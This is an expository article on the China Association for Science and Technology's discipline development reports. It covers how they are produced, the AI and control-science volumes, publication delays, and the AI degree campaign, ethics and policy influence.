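# The China Association for Science and Technology's discipline development reports on artificial intelligence

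## How the discipline development reports are made

The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST, 中国科协) is the national federation of China's scientific societies. Since 2006 it has paid those societies to write discipline development reports (学科发展报告), which are book-length surveys in which specialists review the last few years of work in their field, compare China with other countries and forecast what comes next. The series covers subjects including mechanics, fisheries and sports science. The member society for artificial intelligence is the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence (CAAI, 中国人工智能学会), and editions on AI go through the same procedure as the others.

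### Societies and disciplines

In the preface to CAST's *2006-2007学科发展报告综合卷* (2007), the overview volume of the first round of reports, Han Qide, who chaired CAST at the time, called it a mass organisation of scientific and technical workers and an important force for the state in advancing science. CAST is a federation of national societies and local associations. A national congress elects a national committee, and a standing committee leads the work when the national committee is not in session. The percentages for each branch of science in Hu and Liu's *中国科协“学科发展研究及发布”项目分析* (胡 and 刘, 2016) imply that CAST had about 207 national societies in 2016.

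CAST's member societies write the reports. They are not government departments, but they work close to the officials who read the reports. The crop science society (中国作物学会), founded in 1961, is a voluntary non-profit body, though CAST supervises it and a state research institute hosts it. The China agricultural society (中国农学会) began work on its next five-year plan in 2025, with CAST's action plan for 2035 as one of the plan's two bases, according to the society's newsletter, *学会通讯 2025年第5期* (2025). A vice-minister of agriculture addressed the society's annual meeting by video that November, according to the following issue, *学会通讯 2025年第6期* (2025).

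"Discipline" (学科) is an administrative term in China as well as an academic one. A national standard, GB/T 13745-92, sorts fields into levels, and CAST's call for papers for its 2006 annual meeting required each author to give a second-level discipline from that standard as the first keyword. Graduate degrees have a separate official list, which starts with broad categories such as agriculture and places first-level disciplines (一级学科) one tier below. Crop science is a first-level discipline with the code 0901, which appears at the head of one university's doctoral programme, *“作物学”博士研究生培养方案*. First-level rank matters to researchers because it gives their field a firm place in universities. In academia, AI has come under the name "intelligence science and technology" (智能科学与技术).

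CAST limited the first round to first-level disciplines. It dropped the limit in 2012 and opened the series to any field with substantial recent progress. By 2016 Hu and Liu found that the series included first-level disciplines, second-level disciplines and interdisciplinary fields, along with some subjects that had no official standing. They noted that chemistry was too big for one book and that some small fields had hardly enough news in a year to fill one.

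### Rounds, volumes and money

The series grew out of "blue books" on the state of various disciplines, which CAST produced for four years and replaced with the present project in 2006. The blue books began in 2001 according to Hu and Liu, or in 2002 according to the 2007 overview volume. In the first round of the new series, thirty societies wrote thirty reports. Together with the overview volume, these made 31 books and more than eight million characters. China Science and Technology Press (中国科学技术出版社) published the overview volume in March 2007 in a run of 3,000 copies. The same press appears on the imprint page of CAST's *2012—2013学科发展报告综合卷* (2014) and on editions as recent as 2024.

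Hu and Liu write as insiders: they worked at CAST's society service centre, which had helped organise the series from the beginning. They count eight rounds between 2006 and 2015, with 220 volumes covering 106 disciplines. About 8,000 people had written for the reports and about 20,000 had joined the discussions. CAST ran a round every year at first and every two years from 2012. Later volumes dated 2016–2017 and 2022–2023 fit the two-year schedule, and if CAST skipped no cycle, the 2022–2023 round was the twelfth.

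The budget was small. In its application guide for the 2012–2013 round, CAST (2012) offered 30 projects at 160,000 yuan each, with a total of 310,000 yuan per project over two years, or 9.3 million yuan for the whole round. The same guide offered societies 450,000 yuan for a separate kind of project, the history of a discipline. Hu and Liu put shortage of money and time first among the reasons societies found the work hard.

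The reports also lacked continuity. Of the 106 societies that had taken part by 2015, 54 had done so once, and only six had produced five reports. Most fields therefore have too few reports to trace ten years of change.

CAST's reports are easy to confuse with a set of development strategies for disciplines and frontier fields that extends to 2035. That set consists of a general volume, *中国学科及前沿领域2035发展战略总论*, and 37 companion volumes. CAST's reports cover the previous two or three years and about the next five.

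### One report from start to finish

CAST set out the procedure in its implementing measures (中国科协学科发展引领工程实施办法), which are undated but cite the 14th five-year plan (2021–2025). A steering committee chaired by the first secretary of CAST's secretariat oversees the project. The committee's office, in CAST's science and technology innovation department, runs it.

The office first sets the topics for the round and then selects societies to work on them, by procurement or similar means. Societies once had more initiative, at least officially. According to the 2007 overview volume, they applied freely and a CAST committee on academic exchange made the decision. But in *化学学科发展现状与前景展望*, the Chinese Chemical Society describes its 2006 report, from the same round, as a response to a task assigned by CAST's society department.

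A society with a contract appoints one or two chief scientists, leading figures in the field who set the direction, draw up the outline and check the finished report. A writing group of at least twelve experts, some from abroad, works under them, and academic secretaries handle the logistics. The society may not pass the job to anyone else.

The work takes two years, with results due each year. The writers can use literature surveys, statistics, historical research and comparison, as suits the discipline. They must also hold seminars, and are expected to invite authorities from neighbouring disciplines, teachers, company researchers and officials responsible for the area. The society then seeks comments on a draft. Experts from the steering committee examine the project at its launch, at the annual assessment, at mid-term and before the final text goes to press. CAST can summon a society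 whose work is poor or badly late, order it to fix the problems and, if that fails, take back the money. The procedure has no independent referee, because the reviewers sit on a CAST committee and the society decides whom to invite to its seminars.

Each report then comes out as a separate book. CAST and the society share the copyright, and neither may use the work for profit. The society must also condense its findings into an advisory report for officials.

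CAST asks for each volume to cover the present state of the discipline, its active topics and main advances, a comparison of China with other countries, a five-year forecast and recommendations. A volume usually has a general report (综合报告) on the whole discipline, followed by special reports (专题报告) on its parts. *图书推介* (2014), the book notes of the journal 科技导报, describes this layout in the 2012–2013 chemistry volume. The general report covers international research topics and the progress and prospects of chemistry in China, and eight special reports cover areas that affect the economy and daily life. The volume cites 688 references.

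The crop science society's *2022—2023作物学学科发展报告* (2024) also opens with a general report, followed by 17 special topics. Three cover the main research areas (breeding, cultivation and seeds), thirteen cover particular crops or groups of crops, and one covers smart agriculture. Other volumes probably have a similar structure, since CAST gives every writing group an outline template.

For the 2007 overview volume (综合卷), editors drew general trends from the thirty discipline reports, summarised each report in Chinese and English, and listed the national science prizes for 2005 and 2006. They warned that the thirty disciplines did not represent all of Chinese science, and that the reports differed in structure and in the years they covered.

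### The 2024–2026 basic agronomy report

The China agricultural society, for example, released a report on basic agronomy at its annual meeting in November 2026. *《2024-2026基础农学学科发展报告》发布* (Tian 田, 2026) lists the four branches it covers: agricultural soil science, agrometeorology, crop germplasm resources (the seeds and other living material that breeders use) and smart agriculture. Four chief scientists, three of them academicians, led the work. In each round, the society picks a few branches that are attracting attention and brings in academicians and other experts from research institutes and universities across the country to assess them. Since 2006 it has finished nine rounds covering 63 branches, an average of seven a round.

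Tian does not mention CAST, but most of the other evidence suggests that the report belongs to CAST's series. Agriculture was one of the thirty disciplines in the first round, and a university library's catalogue, *文献检索列表*, lists CAST as chief editor of the 2006–2007 volume and the agricultural society as its author. The catalogue also lists a 2016–2017 agronomy report by the society from the same press. Hu and Liu name the society as one of the six that had taken part five times by 2015. A total of nine today would mean four more reports in the five two-year cycles since then, which is quite plausible. Tian's summary of the contents (recent state, active topics and important advances, comparison with other countries, future trends) also follows CAST's own instructions almost phrase for phrase.

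Two details fit the series less well. CAST allows one or two chief scientists, but this report has four, perhaps one for each branch. Its title also spans three calendar years, while other editions span two. However, when CAST's staff asked societies how long a cycle they wanted, four of the agricultural societies chose three years and none chose two. The report very likely belongs to the series, but there is no direct confirmation from CAST or the publisher.

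Smart agriculture also shows that the boundaries between fields are loose. The crop scientists gave it a special report in the previous round, so two societies have surveyed the same young field within a few years, each from the perspective of its own discipline. The procedure has no step for reconciling their findings.

### Experts and counts

The Chinese Academy of Engineering uses a different method for a similar report, *Engineering Fronts*, which it has published annually since 2017. Analysts start with data, using high-impact papers, patents and science news to identify the topics that count as fronts (Li, 2026, *Report highlights AI driving leap in global engineering fronts*). The 2025 edition lists 94 research fronts and 95 development fronts, and 74 of those 189 are closely related to AI.

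Analysts can identify research fronts fairly mechanically from citation data. For the *Research Fronts* reports, which the Chinese Academy of Sciences has published with the data company Clarivate, they look for clusters of highly cited papers that later papers repeatedly cite together. A cluster that is active and coherent enough counts as a front, and nobody has to assign the papers to a subject by hand.

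The results are much narrower than a discipline. *Engineering research fronts*, an agriculture chapter from the engineering academy's series, includes the crop pan-genome (the full set of genes found across a crop's varieties) and real-time monitoring of crop diseases and pests. Both topics would fit within the agronomists' branches of germplasm and smart agriculture. Soil science, by contrast, has its own researchers, students and laboratories, and it needs a survey whether or not its papers form a cluster this year.

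Counting papers, patents and citations understates new work, which has few citations, and misses work that companies keep secret. It also makes fields in which people publish slowly look less active. A count can't distinguish importance from fashion. The 74 AI-related fronts may show that AI is changing engineering, or partly that many engineers now add AI to what they were already doing. Counts also don't show why a field in China is behind or what to do about it.

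A field's own experts can supply those reasons, but they have a stake in the answer. The Chinese Chemical Society opens its 2006 report by asking what use chemistry still is in a century of life science and information science. Drawing on the Nobel laureate Harold Kroto, it answers that chemistry is more important than ever in such a century. Hu and Liu list publicity for Chinese achievements and for the societies' experts among the benefits of the series. They add that some contributors caught the attention of the National Natural Science Foundation, a major research funder, and went on to win projects or grants from it.

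The 2007 overview volume clearly shows the tilt toward achievements. Its editors give them the first five sections of the opening chapter, about ten pages, and often cite a state prize as proof of quality. Shortcomings get the sixth section, at most four pages, but the editors describe them bluntly. They write that Chinese geologists spend more effort confirming Western theories than proposing their own, and that precision manufacturing trails the industrial countries by 10 to 15 years overall and by 30 in some techniques. They also judge the J-10 fighter, which they praise a few pages earlier, to be a generation behind the American F-22 and F-35.

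The societies do report some bad news, and it can help them, because a field that is fifteen years behind has a good case for more money. But a writing group has little reason to report that its discipline has run out of important problems or should give way to another discipline.

Hu and Liu are less concerned about bias than about the reports' forecasts and advice to decision-makers, which they call weak. They also find the quality uneven from one volume to the next. Researchers seem to make little use of the text. The articles from the reports that Hu and Liu could trace in CNKI, China's main database of academic papers, had about one citation for every ten articles. The reports are also slow to appear, because the work takes two years and the book then has to be produced. The crop scientists' 2022–2023 volume came out in September 2024. Such a delay does little harm in a subject like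 soil science but is serious for anyone writing about AI.

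## What the AI editions say about research directions

CAST's series includes at least three volumes on control science and engineering (控制科学与工程), a field that overlaps with AI. It may also include a volume on AI itself, which CAAI would be the natural author of, under the name "intelligence science and technology", but there is no firm evidence of one. There is also no firm evidence of a computer science volume by the China Computer Federation (CCF) or an image and graphics volume by the China Society of Image and Graphics.

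The missing technical judgements are a bigger gap. Hu and Liu give dates and download counts for the control volumes but do not describe their contents. The titles do not show which advances the writers singled out, how they ranked China or what they recommended, so finding out would require reading the volumes themselves.

### The volumes on record

When Hu and Liu searched CNKI for articles from the reports, they found these for control science:

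| Years in title | Published | Articles | Citations | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–2008 | February 2008 | 21 | 0 | 423 |
| 2010–2011 | April 2011 | 28 | 2 | 1,258 |
| 2012–2013 | April 2014 | 27 | 2 | 2,204 |

That makes four citations for 76 articles, about half the rate for all the reports Hu and Liu found. Downloads were also below average, at 51 per article compared with 79. Hu and Liu do not name the society behind each volume, but it was presumably the Chinese Association of Automation, since this is its field.

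Their search found only 28 reports, a small fraction of the series, so it can't show whether CAAI wrote a volume. They also list command and control (指挥与控制) among the little-known disciplines that the series brought to wider notice, but they don't give a year for its report.

Control science belongs on the list because Chinese researchers define automation broadly. *On challenges in automation science and technology* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the study of systems that run automatically or autonomously and are meant to assist, replace or extend human physical and mental labour. The article includes pattern recognition, intelligent systems and robotics, alongside older subjects such as navigation and measurement. Much of what other people call AI would fit that description. But the article appeared seven years after the latest control volume in the table, and the earlier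 writers may have defined the field differently.

The blue books that preceded the series covered image and graphics research. Zhang Yujin (章, 2004) wrote a seven-page statistical chapter on the field's development in 2003 for the 2004 blue book, and a three-page item on a national conference that the image and graphics society had organised. Neither text is evidence of a later volume.

Several other publications are easy to mistake for editions of the CAST series. CCF publishes its own progress reports. The one for 2020–2021, which CCF (2021) announced in November, has 14 articles, chosen from 23 papers after review. They cover selected topics rather than the whole discipline, including computer architecture, technology that combines vision with language, and knowledge graphs (networks of linked facts). CAAI's white papers and *中国信息科学2035发展战略*, the information science volume of the 2035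 strategy set, are also separate from the CAST series.

### What counts as AI

A writing group has to decide what belongs to its discipline before surveying the field. A volume on control could cover a face-recognition system as pattern recognition, a volume on computer science could cover it as computer vision, and an image and graphics society could also claim it. Each society might well compare the system with different foreign work.

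Until the late 1990s, most people regarded AI as a second-level discipline within computer science, according to Cai Zixing and Cai Yufeng (2025) in *人工智能学科体系的构建与探讨*. They find that AI still has no agreed definition. Different textbook writers stress thinking like a human, acting like a human, thinking rationally or acting rationally. Cai and Cai define the discipline as the study, design and use of intelligent machines, and divide it into scientific foundations, technical methods and applications.

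The foundations are three schools of thought. Symbolists treat thinking as manipulating symbols and try to reproduce the mind's functions with logic. Connectionists start from neurons and imitate the brain's structure, which leads to neural networks. Behaviourists believe that intelligence comes from perceiving and acting in the real world and needs no internal reasoning. Their example is the six-legged walking robot built by the American roboticist Rodney Brooks.

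For technical methods, Cai and Cai add knowledge to the usual data, algorithms and computing power. They consider the view that AI can rely on data alone one-sided. The applications range from theorem proving and speech recognition to smart farming and smart cities.

A society could easily turn this scheme into a contents page, but its proportions are odd for 2025. It gives the three schools equal weight, although the main recent successes that Cai and Cai mention, including the work behind the 2024 Nobel prizes in physics and chemistry, are connectionist. Their section on algorithms covers ChatGPT and DeepSeek in one sentence and lists the programming languages Python and C++ among the outstanding AI algorithms. A book that followed this plan would have plenty of room for expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists) but rather little for the systems most people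 now mean by AI.

Li Guojie (2025), in *What kind of discipline is artificial intelligence exactly?*, focuses more on why the field is hard to plan. Li, a computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, used to describe AI as a branch of computer science but has changed his mind. In traditional computer science, he argues, people define a problem exactly and write rules for solving it. A sorting program, for instance, uses one fixed method that works for any list. In AI, the class of problems often has no exact definition, so the system works on the case at hand, uses whatever regularities that case has, and often guesses and checks.

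According to Li Guojie, two kinds of problem suit this approach. The first kind has too many possibilities to search. A protein of 100 amino acids has about 10^95 possible structures in theory, but a neural network can find a good answer without trying them all, because it learns patterns that many of them share. The second kind is the "wicked" problem, which has no agreed definition and no single right answer. His examples include translating a classical Chinese work into English.

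Li borrows the term "pre-paradigm" from Thomas Kuhn, the philosopher of science. In Kuhn's account, a science matures when its researchers come to share a paradigm, a set of theories, methods and standards. Before that, rival schools disagree even about which questions matter. Li thinks AI is still at that stage. The Transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, dominates deep learning, but he does not think it has played a key part in symbolic reasoning, causal learning or robotics. He also does not think existing benchmarks can fully measure whether a system is intelligent.

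This is more convincing about theory than about practice. Researchers do not agree on what intelligence is, but many have converged on large models. *人工智能产业发展研究报告（2025年）* (2025), from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, charts the progress of leading Chinese and foreign language models in basic ability and reasoning. That is a workable common standard for comparing countries, even if it leaves out robots and much else.

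Li Guojie also points out that once an AI technique is reliable and well understood, people tend to stop calling it AI and treat it as ordinary software. His examples include text recognition, databases and image processing. A survey of AI could therefore leave out some of the field's most useful results because another discipline has taken them over.

In 2026, an advisory group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences counted ethics and governance as part of the discipline, whereas Cai and Cai's scheme includes neither. Li warns that a system with a badly chosen goal could carry out a harmful task very efficiently, but he does not make safety a branch of the field. A society that adopted the advisory group's definition would probably need lawyers and social scientists in its writing group as well as engineers.

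The definition can also affect how well China appears to be doing. CAICT estimates that China's core AI industry passed 900 billion yuan in 2024. If applications are a third of the discipline, as in Cai and Cai's scheme, a writing group can reasonably present that figure as progress in the discipline, though it would hardly matter in a survey of theory.

### Two forecasts

There is no forecast from an AI volume to check, but other predictions give some idea of how hard this field is to forecast.

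Li Guojie recalls that when AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, many people concluded that AI suited only problems with clear boundaries and fixed rules. Progress in translation and in generating text and images proved them wrong. The view was respectable at the time, and a writing group in CAST's 2016–2017 round could easily have based a five-year forecast on it. That forecast would have run to the end of 2022, by which time ChatGPT had been released.

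Cai and Cai list qualities that people want from AI, including thinking, desire, interest, emotion and consciousness. They expect machines to show these qualities to some degree one day, but not for a long time. If thinking includes working through a hard problem step by step, the best models could do that well by 2026, but whether any machine has desires or consciousness is still in dispute.

Cai and Cai's prediction was already doubtful before it was published. In an earlier issue of the same journal, Liu Zhiyuan and Sun Honghang (刘 and 孙, 2025) reviewed 2024 and described developers as already working to improve complex reasoning. Part of the problem is that Cai and Cai gave one date for very different abilities. A discipline report could make the same mistake by forecasting the future of "AI" as a whole instead of treating its parts separately.

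### The effect of a two-year cycle

The first two control volumes came out in February 2008 and April 2011, too early to cover much of the second year in either title. After CAST moved to two-year rounds, the 2012–2013 volume came out in April 2014, a few months after its period had ended. If no others came out in between, readers waited about three years for each new volume. The second wait included 2012, when a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin and deep learning began to spread rapidly.

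Work on the crop scientists' 2022–2023 volume started in early 2022, and the volume was published in September 2024. If an AI volume had followed the same schedule, its writers would have written their first outline months before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, then had to rethink it halfway through. Their newest material would have been about nine months old at publication.

The book would have looked even more dated three months later, in December 2024, when OpenAI formally released Sora, which makes videos of up to 20 seconds from a written description. The same month, Google introduced Gemini 2.0, and its subsidiary DeepMind introduced Genie 2, which turns a single picture and a short description into a 3D world that people can play in. Liu and Sun count all three among the year's advances, but they came too late for the book to include.

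The survey would become more outdated during the wait for the next volume than it did during printing. If that wait lasted another two years, readers in August 2026 would still be relying on a survey that stopped at the end of 2023. It would be 32 months out of date, and more than half of its five-year forecast period would be over.

Comparisons between countries suffer most from the reports' slow production. A lead in language models may be gone by the time a report comes out, although a lag as long as the one in precision manufacturing will remain. The parts on slower-changing matters, such as which subfields lack researchers or where a basic theory is missing, should age best. Slow production even helps somewhat there, because the writers have had time to see which of the previous year's results held up.

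Journal articles are published faster, but they have the same problem on a smaller scale. Cai and Cai submitted theirs in May 2024, revised it in January 2025 and were still consulting web pages that March. It came out in the journal's eighth issue of 2025. The published text includes the Nobel prizes of October 2024, which were announced after they submitted it. Li Guojie's article took about three and a half months from submission to publication.

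Most engineering societies did not ask CAST for a faster cycle. In the survey that Hu and Liu report, five of them chose a two-year cycle and only one chose a yearly cycle. But the survey dates from 2016 or earlier and covered engineering as a whole. Hu and Liu suggested giving each discipline some freedom to set its own cycle within a broadly common timetable. They also wanted CAST to put the reports in a free online database to get more readers and citations. Online publication would also let a writing group update a chapter on language models without waiting for the next round. Yearly surveys of AI are possible, since CAICT had its report for 2025 ready by February 2026.

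## Talent, governance and the route into policy

The AI-related volumes' recommendations on degree programmes, staffing, ethics or regulation are also unknown. CAST does not list talent or ethics among the topics it requires, so each writing group probably decided how much to say about them.

CAAI probably did write a volume for the 2009–2010 round. CAST's overview volume for that round, *2009-2010学科发展报告综合卷*, lists a writing group of 26 people, including Zhong Yixin, who was CAAI's president in 2003. CAST had commissioned 27 societies in 2009, so the group seems to have had about one member from each. Zhong had also spent years campaigning for AI degrees, and a volume from his society would very likely have argued for them too.

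### The campaign for an AI degree

At CAAI's national conference in December 2001, some scholars proposed new undergraduate degrees in intelligence science and technology. At the time, "pattern recognition and intelligent systems" was the only graduate discipline in the official lists with the word for intelligent (智能) in its title.

That changed after October 2002, when the State Council's degree office let universities create new disciplines inside the first-level disciplines in which they could already award doctorates. In *智能科学与技术学科的建设与发展问题*, Liu Hong, Wang Wansen and Yin Yixin (2003) counted ten new programmes with "intelligent" in the title. Together with the old one, these fell under nine first-level disciplines, including civil engineering and weapons science. Liu, Wang and Yin complained that some academics and companies attached the word to their existing work for show, and feared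 that this would harm the field's reputation.

They wanted a first-level discipline with its own degrees from bachelor's to doctorate and five branches: AI theory, machine perception, intelligent information processing, robots, and applications. One reason was that researchers who came from computing or automation had no common theoretical grounding. They also pointed out that the important national societies each had a first-level discipline behind them, which CAAI lacked.

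Their plan for getting a first-level discipline was openly political. They called it "surrounding the cities from the countryside" (农村包围城市), after Mao's strategy of building up rural bases first. Universities without particular strength in traditional information technology would open the first master's and doctoral programmes, and CAAI's members would seek support from national leaders and the State Council's degree committee. Universities would use the 2002 rule to create second-level disciplines with matching names, which could easily be merged into a first-level one later. CAAI would also assemble experts to prepare for an official review panel.

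The undergraduate degree started at Peking University, which filed its programme with the education ministry in December 2003 and had approval by March 2004. In March 2005 the ministry approved three more, at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, Nankai University and Xidian University. By then CAAI's education committee had held four meetings on the degree, with representatives of about a hundred universities.

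The committee also sent the ministry a formal recommendation to offer the degree at several universities. Zhong Yixin, Liu Hong and two colleagues published part of it as *在若干高校设置“智能科学与技术”本科专业的建议* (about 2005). They argued that degrees in electronics, automation and computing covered most of information handling, but not how to turn information into knowledge and then into a plan of action.

Their evidence on jobs is thinner. Zhong and colleagues estimated that China needed at least 20,000 specialists. They based this on projects and staff numbers at universities and some companies, but did not show the calculation. They also estimated that graduate schools planned to admit more than 4,000 students a year in related fields. At that rate, the schools would take in 20,000 people in five years without any new undergraduate degree. They expected demand to grow quickly, so there may still have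 been a shortage. But some of the graduate jobs they listed, such as helping in the laboratories of new AI programmes, depended on the expansion. Zhong and Liu also worked at two of the four universities that already had the degree.

The recommendation mentions the approvals of March 2005, so it can't have caused them. The earlier conference and meetings may have helped, although each university made its own application. All four approvals came before CAST started its report series in 2006, and CAAI did not need a discipline report to put its case to the ministry.

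First-level status took much longer and came almost two decades after Liu Hong and colleagues had asked for it. On September 13, 2022, the ministry released a new catalogue of graduate disciplines, in which intelligence science and technology became a first-level discipline in the interdisciplinary category, according to Peking University's *2022 National AI Deans Forum held in Beijing* (2022).

### A lasting shortage

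Complaints about talent continued long after the first degrees opened. In its 2017 AI plan, the State Council wrote that the supply of top AI talent fell far short of demand (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). CAST (2018) said it commissioned a series of textbooks on AI, cloud computing and big data because talent was needed. The blurb for the AI textbook describes people who can combine AI with another field as extremely scarce. In a May 2023 speech, Bai Chunli, a former president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, still listed a serious lack of top talent among the three main problems of Chinese AI (环球网, *中科院原院长白春礼:2030年我国人工智能核心产业规模将超过1万亿元*, 2023).

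These complaints concern different kinds of specialist. Another theorist is little help to a factory that needs an engineer who understands both AI and machine tools, and a new undergraduate degree takes many years to produce a leading researcher. Demand also grew enormously after 2005, so a shortage in 2023 does not mean that the early degrees failed. None of these sources gives a figure for how many specialists would be enough. Most of the people making these complaints worked for universities, institutes or societies that would gain from new programmes.

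Societies also support researchers directly. In 2023 the automation association backed 16 young scientists through a CAST programme and seven through a similar one in Beijing, according to its review of the year, 中国自动化学会 (2024). These 23 people are a tiny number relative to a national shortage, though the support may help them considerably.

### Ethics and safety

Ethics was almost absent from the campaign for the degree. Liu Hong and colleagues wanted graduates to know the regulations on intelligent products and services, but their long list of courses, which includes smart cards and expert systems, has no course on ethics.

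CAST's own requests on ethics are more recent. In April 2023 it issued *2023年全国科学道德和学风建设宣讲教育工作要点*, a national work plan on research integrity, with the education and science ministries, three national academies, the National Natural Science Foundation and the defence science agency. Three of its 17 items deal with ethics governance. The eight bodies pledged to help set up a China society for science and technology ethics (中国科技伦理学会), hold forums, study ethical problems in advance, draft norms, train ethics specialists and advise the party and government. CAST leads the publicity work, which includes an essay contest and a television programme. Another item covers ethics teaching for new students and young researchers.

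The work plan does not mention AI, but it calls for proposals in "key fields" to carry out a 2022 national policy on the ethics of science and technology, which lists AI, life sciences and medicine as priorities for research on legislation. Most of the plan is about how scientists should behave. It contains nothing on testing an AI system before release, liability for harm or keeping a very capable system under control. A writing group could follow CAST's ethics agenda closely and still leave out most of what AI safety researchers study.

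Chinese scientists' advice on AI varied widely in how much it covered governance. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Recommendations for the Development of the AI Industry in China* (2019), written by a task force under Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, called for national coordination, demonstration projects, stronger component makers, new research centres and the training of interdisciplinary specialists. None of its five recommendations concerns ethics or safety. The task force was far more worried about robots, judging that Chinese industrial robots were at least 5 to 10 years behind those of advanced countries in reliability and value for money.

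Yet in 2018 Tan Tieniu, deputy secretary-general of the same academy, had made risk a prominent theme of a lecture on AI to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature. In the lecture, translated by DigiChina in *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, Tan (2018) warned that AI could lead to loss of privacy and of control over security, and to a breakdown of ethical order. He also cited *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by 14 institutions, including Oxford, Cambridge and OpenAI, on possible attacks. The difference probably comes from the audience, since legislators need to know what they may have to regulate, while Zhang's group was advising on how to build an industry.

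Governance was already on the State Council's agenda before either text appeared. In its 2017 plan, the State Council aimed to have ethical norms and regulations in some areas by 2020, an initial system of AI laws and the ability to assess and control AI's security risks by 2025, and a more complete legal system by 2030. A society that recommended AI regulation after 2017 was therefore supporting an official goal, although it could still influence the details.

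CAST also co-hosts the World AI Conference in Shanghai with the science ministry, the internet regulator and other bodies. *关于2023世界人工智能大会情况介绍* lists being a chamber for discussing governance (治理议事厅) as one of the conference's roles, but the programme it gives for one of the 2023 venues is mainly about the metaverse and software developers.

### Ways to reach officials

The advisory report that accompanies each discipline report probably has a better chance of affecting a decision than the main report, which few people read. It is also harder to trace, because such papers usually circulate internally.

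Societies also write advisory papers outside the series. The Chinese Association of Automation (中国自动化学会) produced nearly ten in 2023. One dealt with the security of industrial control systems, and another with how China could lead in general-purpose AI while keeping its development "rational and healthy". The association also won approval for teams of expert advisers on medical robots and on the energy internet. In its review of the year, it counts the papers among its achievements but does not mention who read them or what came of them.

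CAST's annual meeting is another source of advice. CAST planned 118 specialist forums for July 2026, 20 more than the year before, with 96 national societies taking part, according to Lin (林, 2026) in *第二十八届中国科协年会7月举办*. The Guangming Online news article *第二十八届中国科协年会前瞻* (2026) reported that CAST also set rules for choosing chairs and speakers, organising debate, summarising experts' views and writing advisory reports. The forums were to include sessions on questions experts disagree about. Two forums, in Inner Mongolia and Yunnan, combined field visits with closed-door discussions on subjects such as strategic minerals, to produce recommendations for decision-makers.

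CAAI's part in the meeting included a forum on AI in aircraft design. The aeronautics society led the forum and supplied the engineering problems, while CAAI contributed its knowledge of algorithms and models. Similar cooperation could also help societies whose discipline reports overlap.

CAST chose the forum topics to fit the tasks in the 15th five-year plan (2026–2030). Advice that starts from officials' own priorities is easier for them to use, but it will also tend to resemble later policy even if no official reads it.

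The societies also face strong competition. Huang Lin (黄, 2013), in *为什么做,做什么和发展战略*, calls the Chinese Academy of Sciences' division for information technology the country's highest advisory body on information science. In 2012 the division asked Huang to organise a strategy study of control science, just as CAST was starting a round of reports that included its own volume on the subject. Researchers had already presented 34 survey reports at two workshops for Huang's project. The academy's website also carries *中国信息科学2035发展战略*, which lists its own priorities and policy recommendations.

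The same people often use several of these channels. Bai Chunli headed the expert group for CAST's 2009–2010 overview volume before becoming president of the academy. Tan, who lectured to the legislators, was on the editorial committee for CAST's textbooks. If an idea from one of them appeared in a policy, it would be hard to tell which institution it had come through.

### Influence on the 2017 plan

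To show that a report influenced policy, a society would have to establish that officials received and cited it, that a later policy matches it, and that the policy would have been different without it. The last is the hardest to prove, and a match alone is weak evidence because many people may have been asking for the same thing.

The education provisions of the 2017 plan are a good test because they resemble what CAAI's members had wanted. The State Council called for AI majors, work toward a first-level AI discipline, AI schools at pilot universities and more places for master's and doctoral students. It also encouraged "AI + X" programmes, which combine AI with another subject such as biology or law.

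CAAI's education committee submitted its recommendation to the education ministry, but about 12 years before the plan. There is no evidence that a discipline report on AI reached the people who drafted the plan. CAST's current procedure requires an advisory report, but this does not show that one arrived or that anybody read it.

The plan does not refer to CAAI, but this means very little because the State Council did not list its sources. Chinese leaders often respond to advice by writing an instruction (批示) on the paper they receive, which would be better evidence of influence. No such instruction is known for CAAI's recommendation or for a discipline report on AI.

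The 2017 plan closely matches the request Liu Hong and colleagues made in 2003 for a first-level discipline. They had also wanted universities to set up dedicated departments. On interdisciplinary training, the plan is at least as close to the advice of Zhang Bo's task force. The academy published that advice in English in 2019, but the text does not mention the plan and its newest dated example is from 2015, so the task force may well have done its work before the State Council wrote the plan. If so, the drafters could have taken the idea from the academy, from CAAI or from neither.

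Without CAAI, the plan would probably still have had a large section on talent. Between 2005 and 2017, deep learning transformed the field, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, and other governments published AI strategies. The State Council described AI as a focus of international competition and noted that developed countries were making plans for top talent. A plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 would very likely have asked universities to train more people anyway.

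CAAI's campaign may have had more effect on how the state could carry out the plan. By 2017 some universities had been teaching intelligence science for more than a decade, so officials who wanted to expand AI education could build on existing courses, teachers and a rough outline of the discipline. The campaign had helped create these without any discipline report.

The case for CAAI's influence on the 2022 catalogue is stronger. The State Council had written about an "AI" discipline, but the ministry chose "intelligence science and technology", the name that CAAI's president had proposed in 2001. That is unlikely to be a coincidence, but the ministry had used the name for undergraduate degrees since 2004 and could have carried it over without consulting the society again.

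Huai Jinpeng, who had overseen the textbook series as CAST's party secretary, became education minister in 2021, a year before the catalogue came out. He would have known the societies and their wishes well, but that does not show he acted on them.

Even the first of the four conditions remains unproven for the AI discipline reports. A dated advisory report with a list of recipients would settle whether officials received one. To establish any effect on the 2017 plan, a historian would probably need earlier drafts or interviews with the drafters to find out when the first-level discipline was added and who suggested it.
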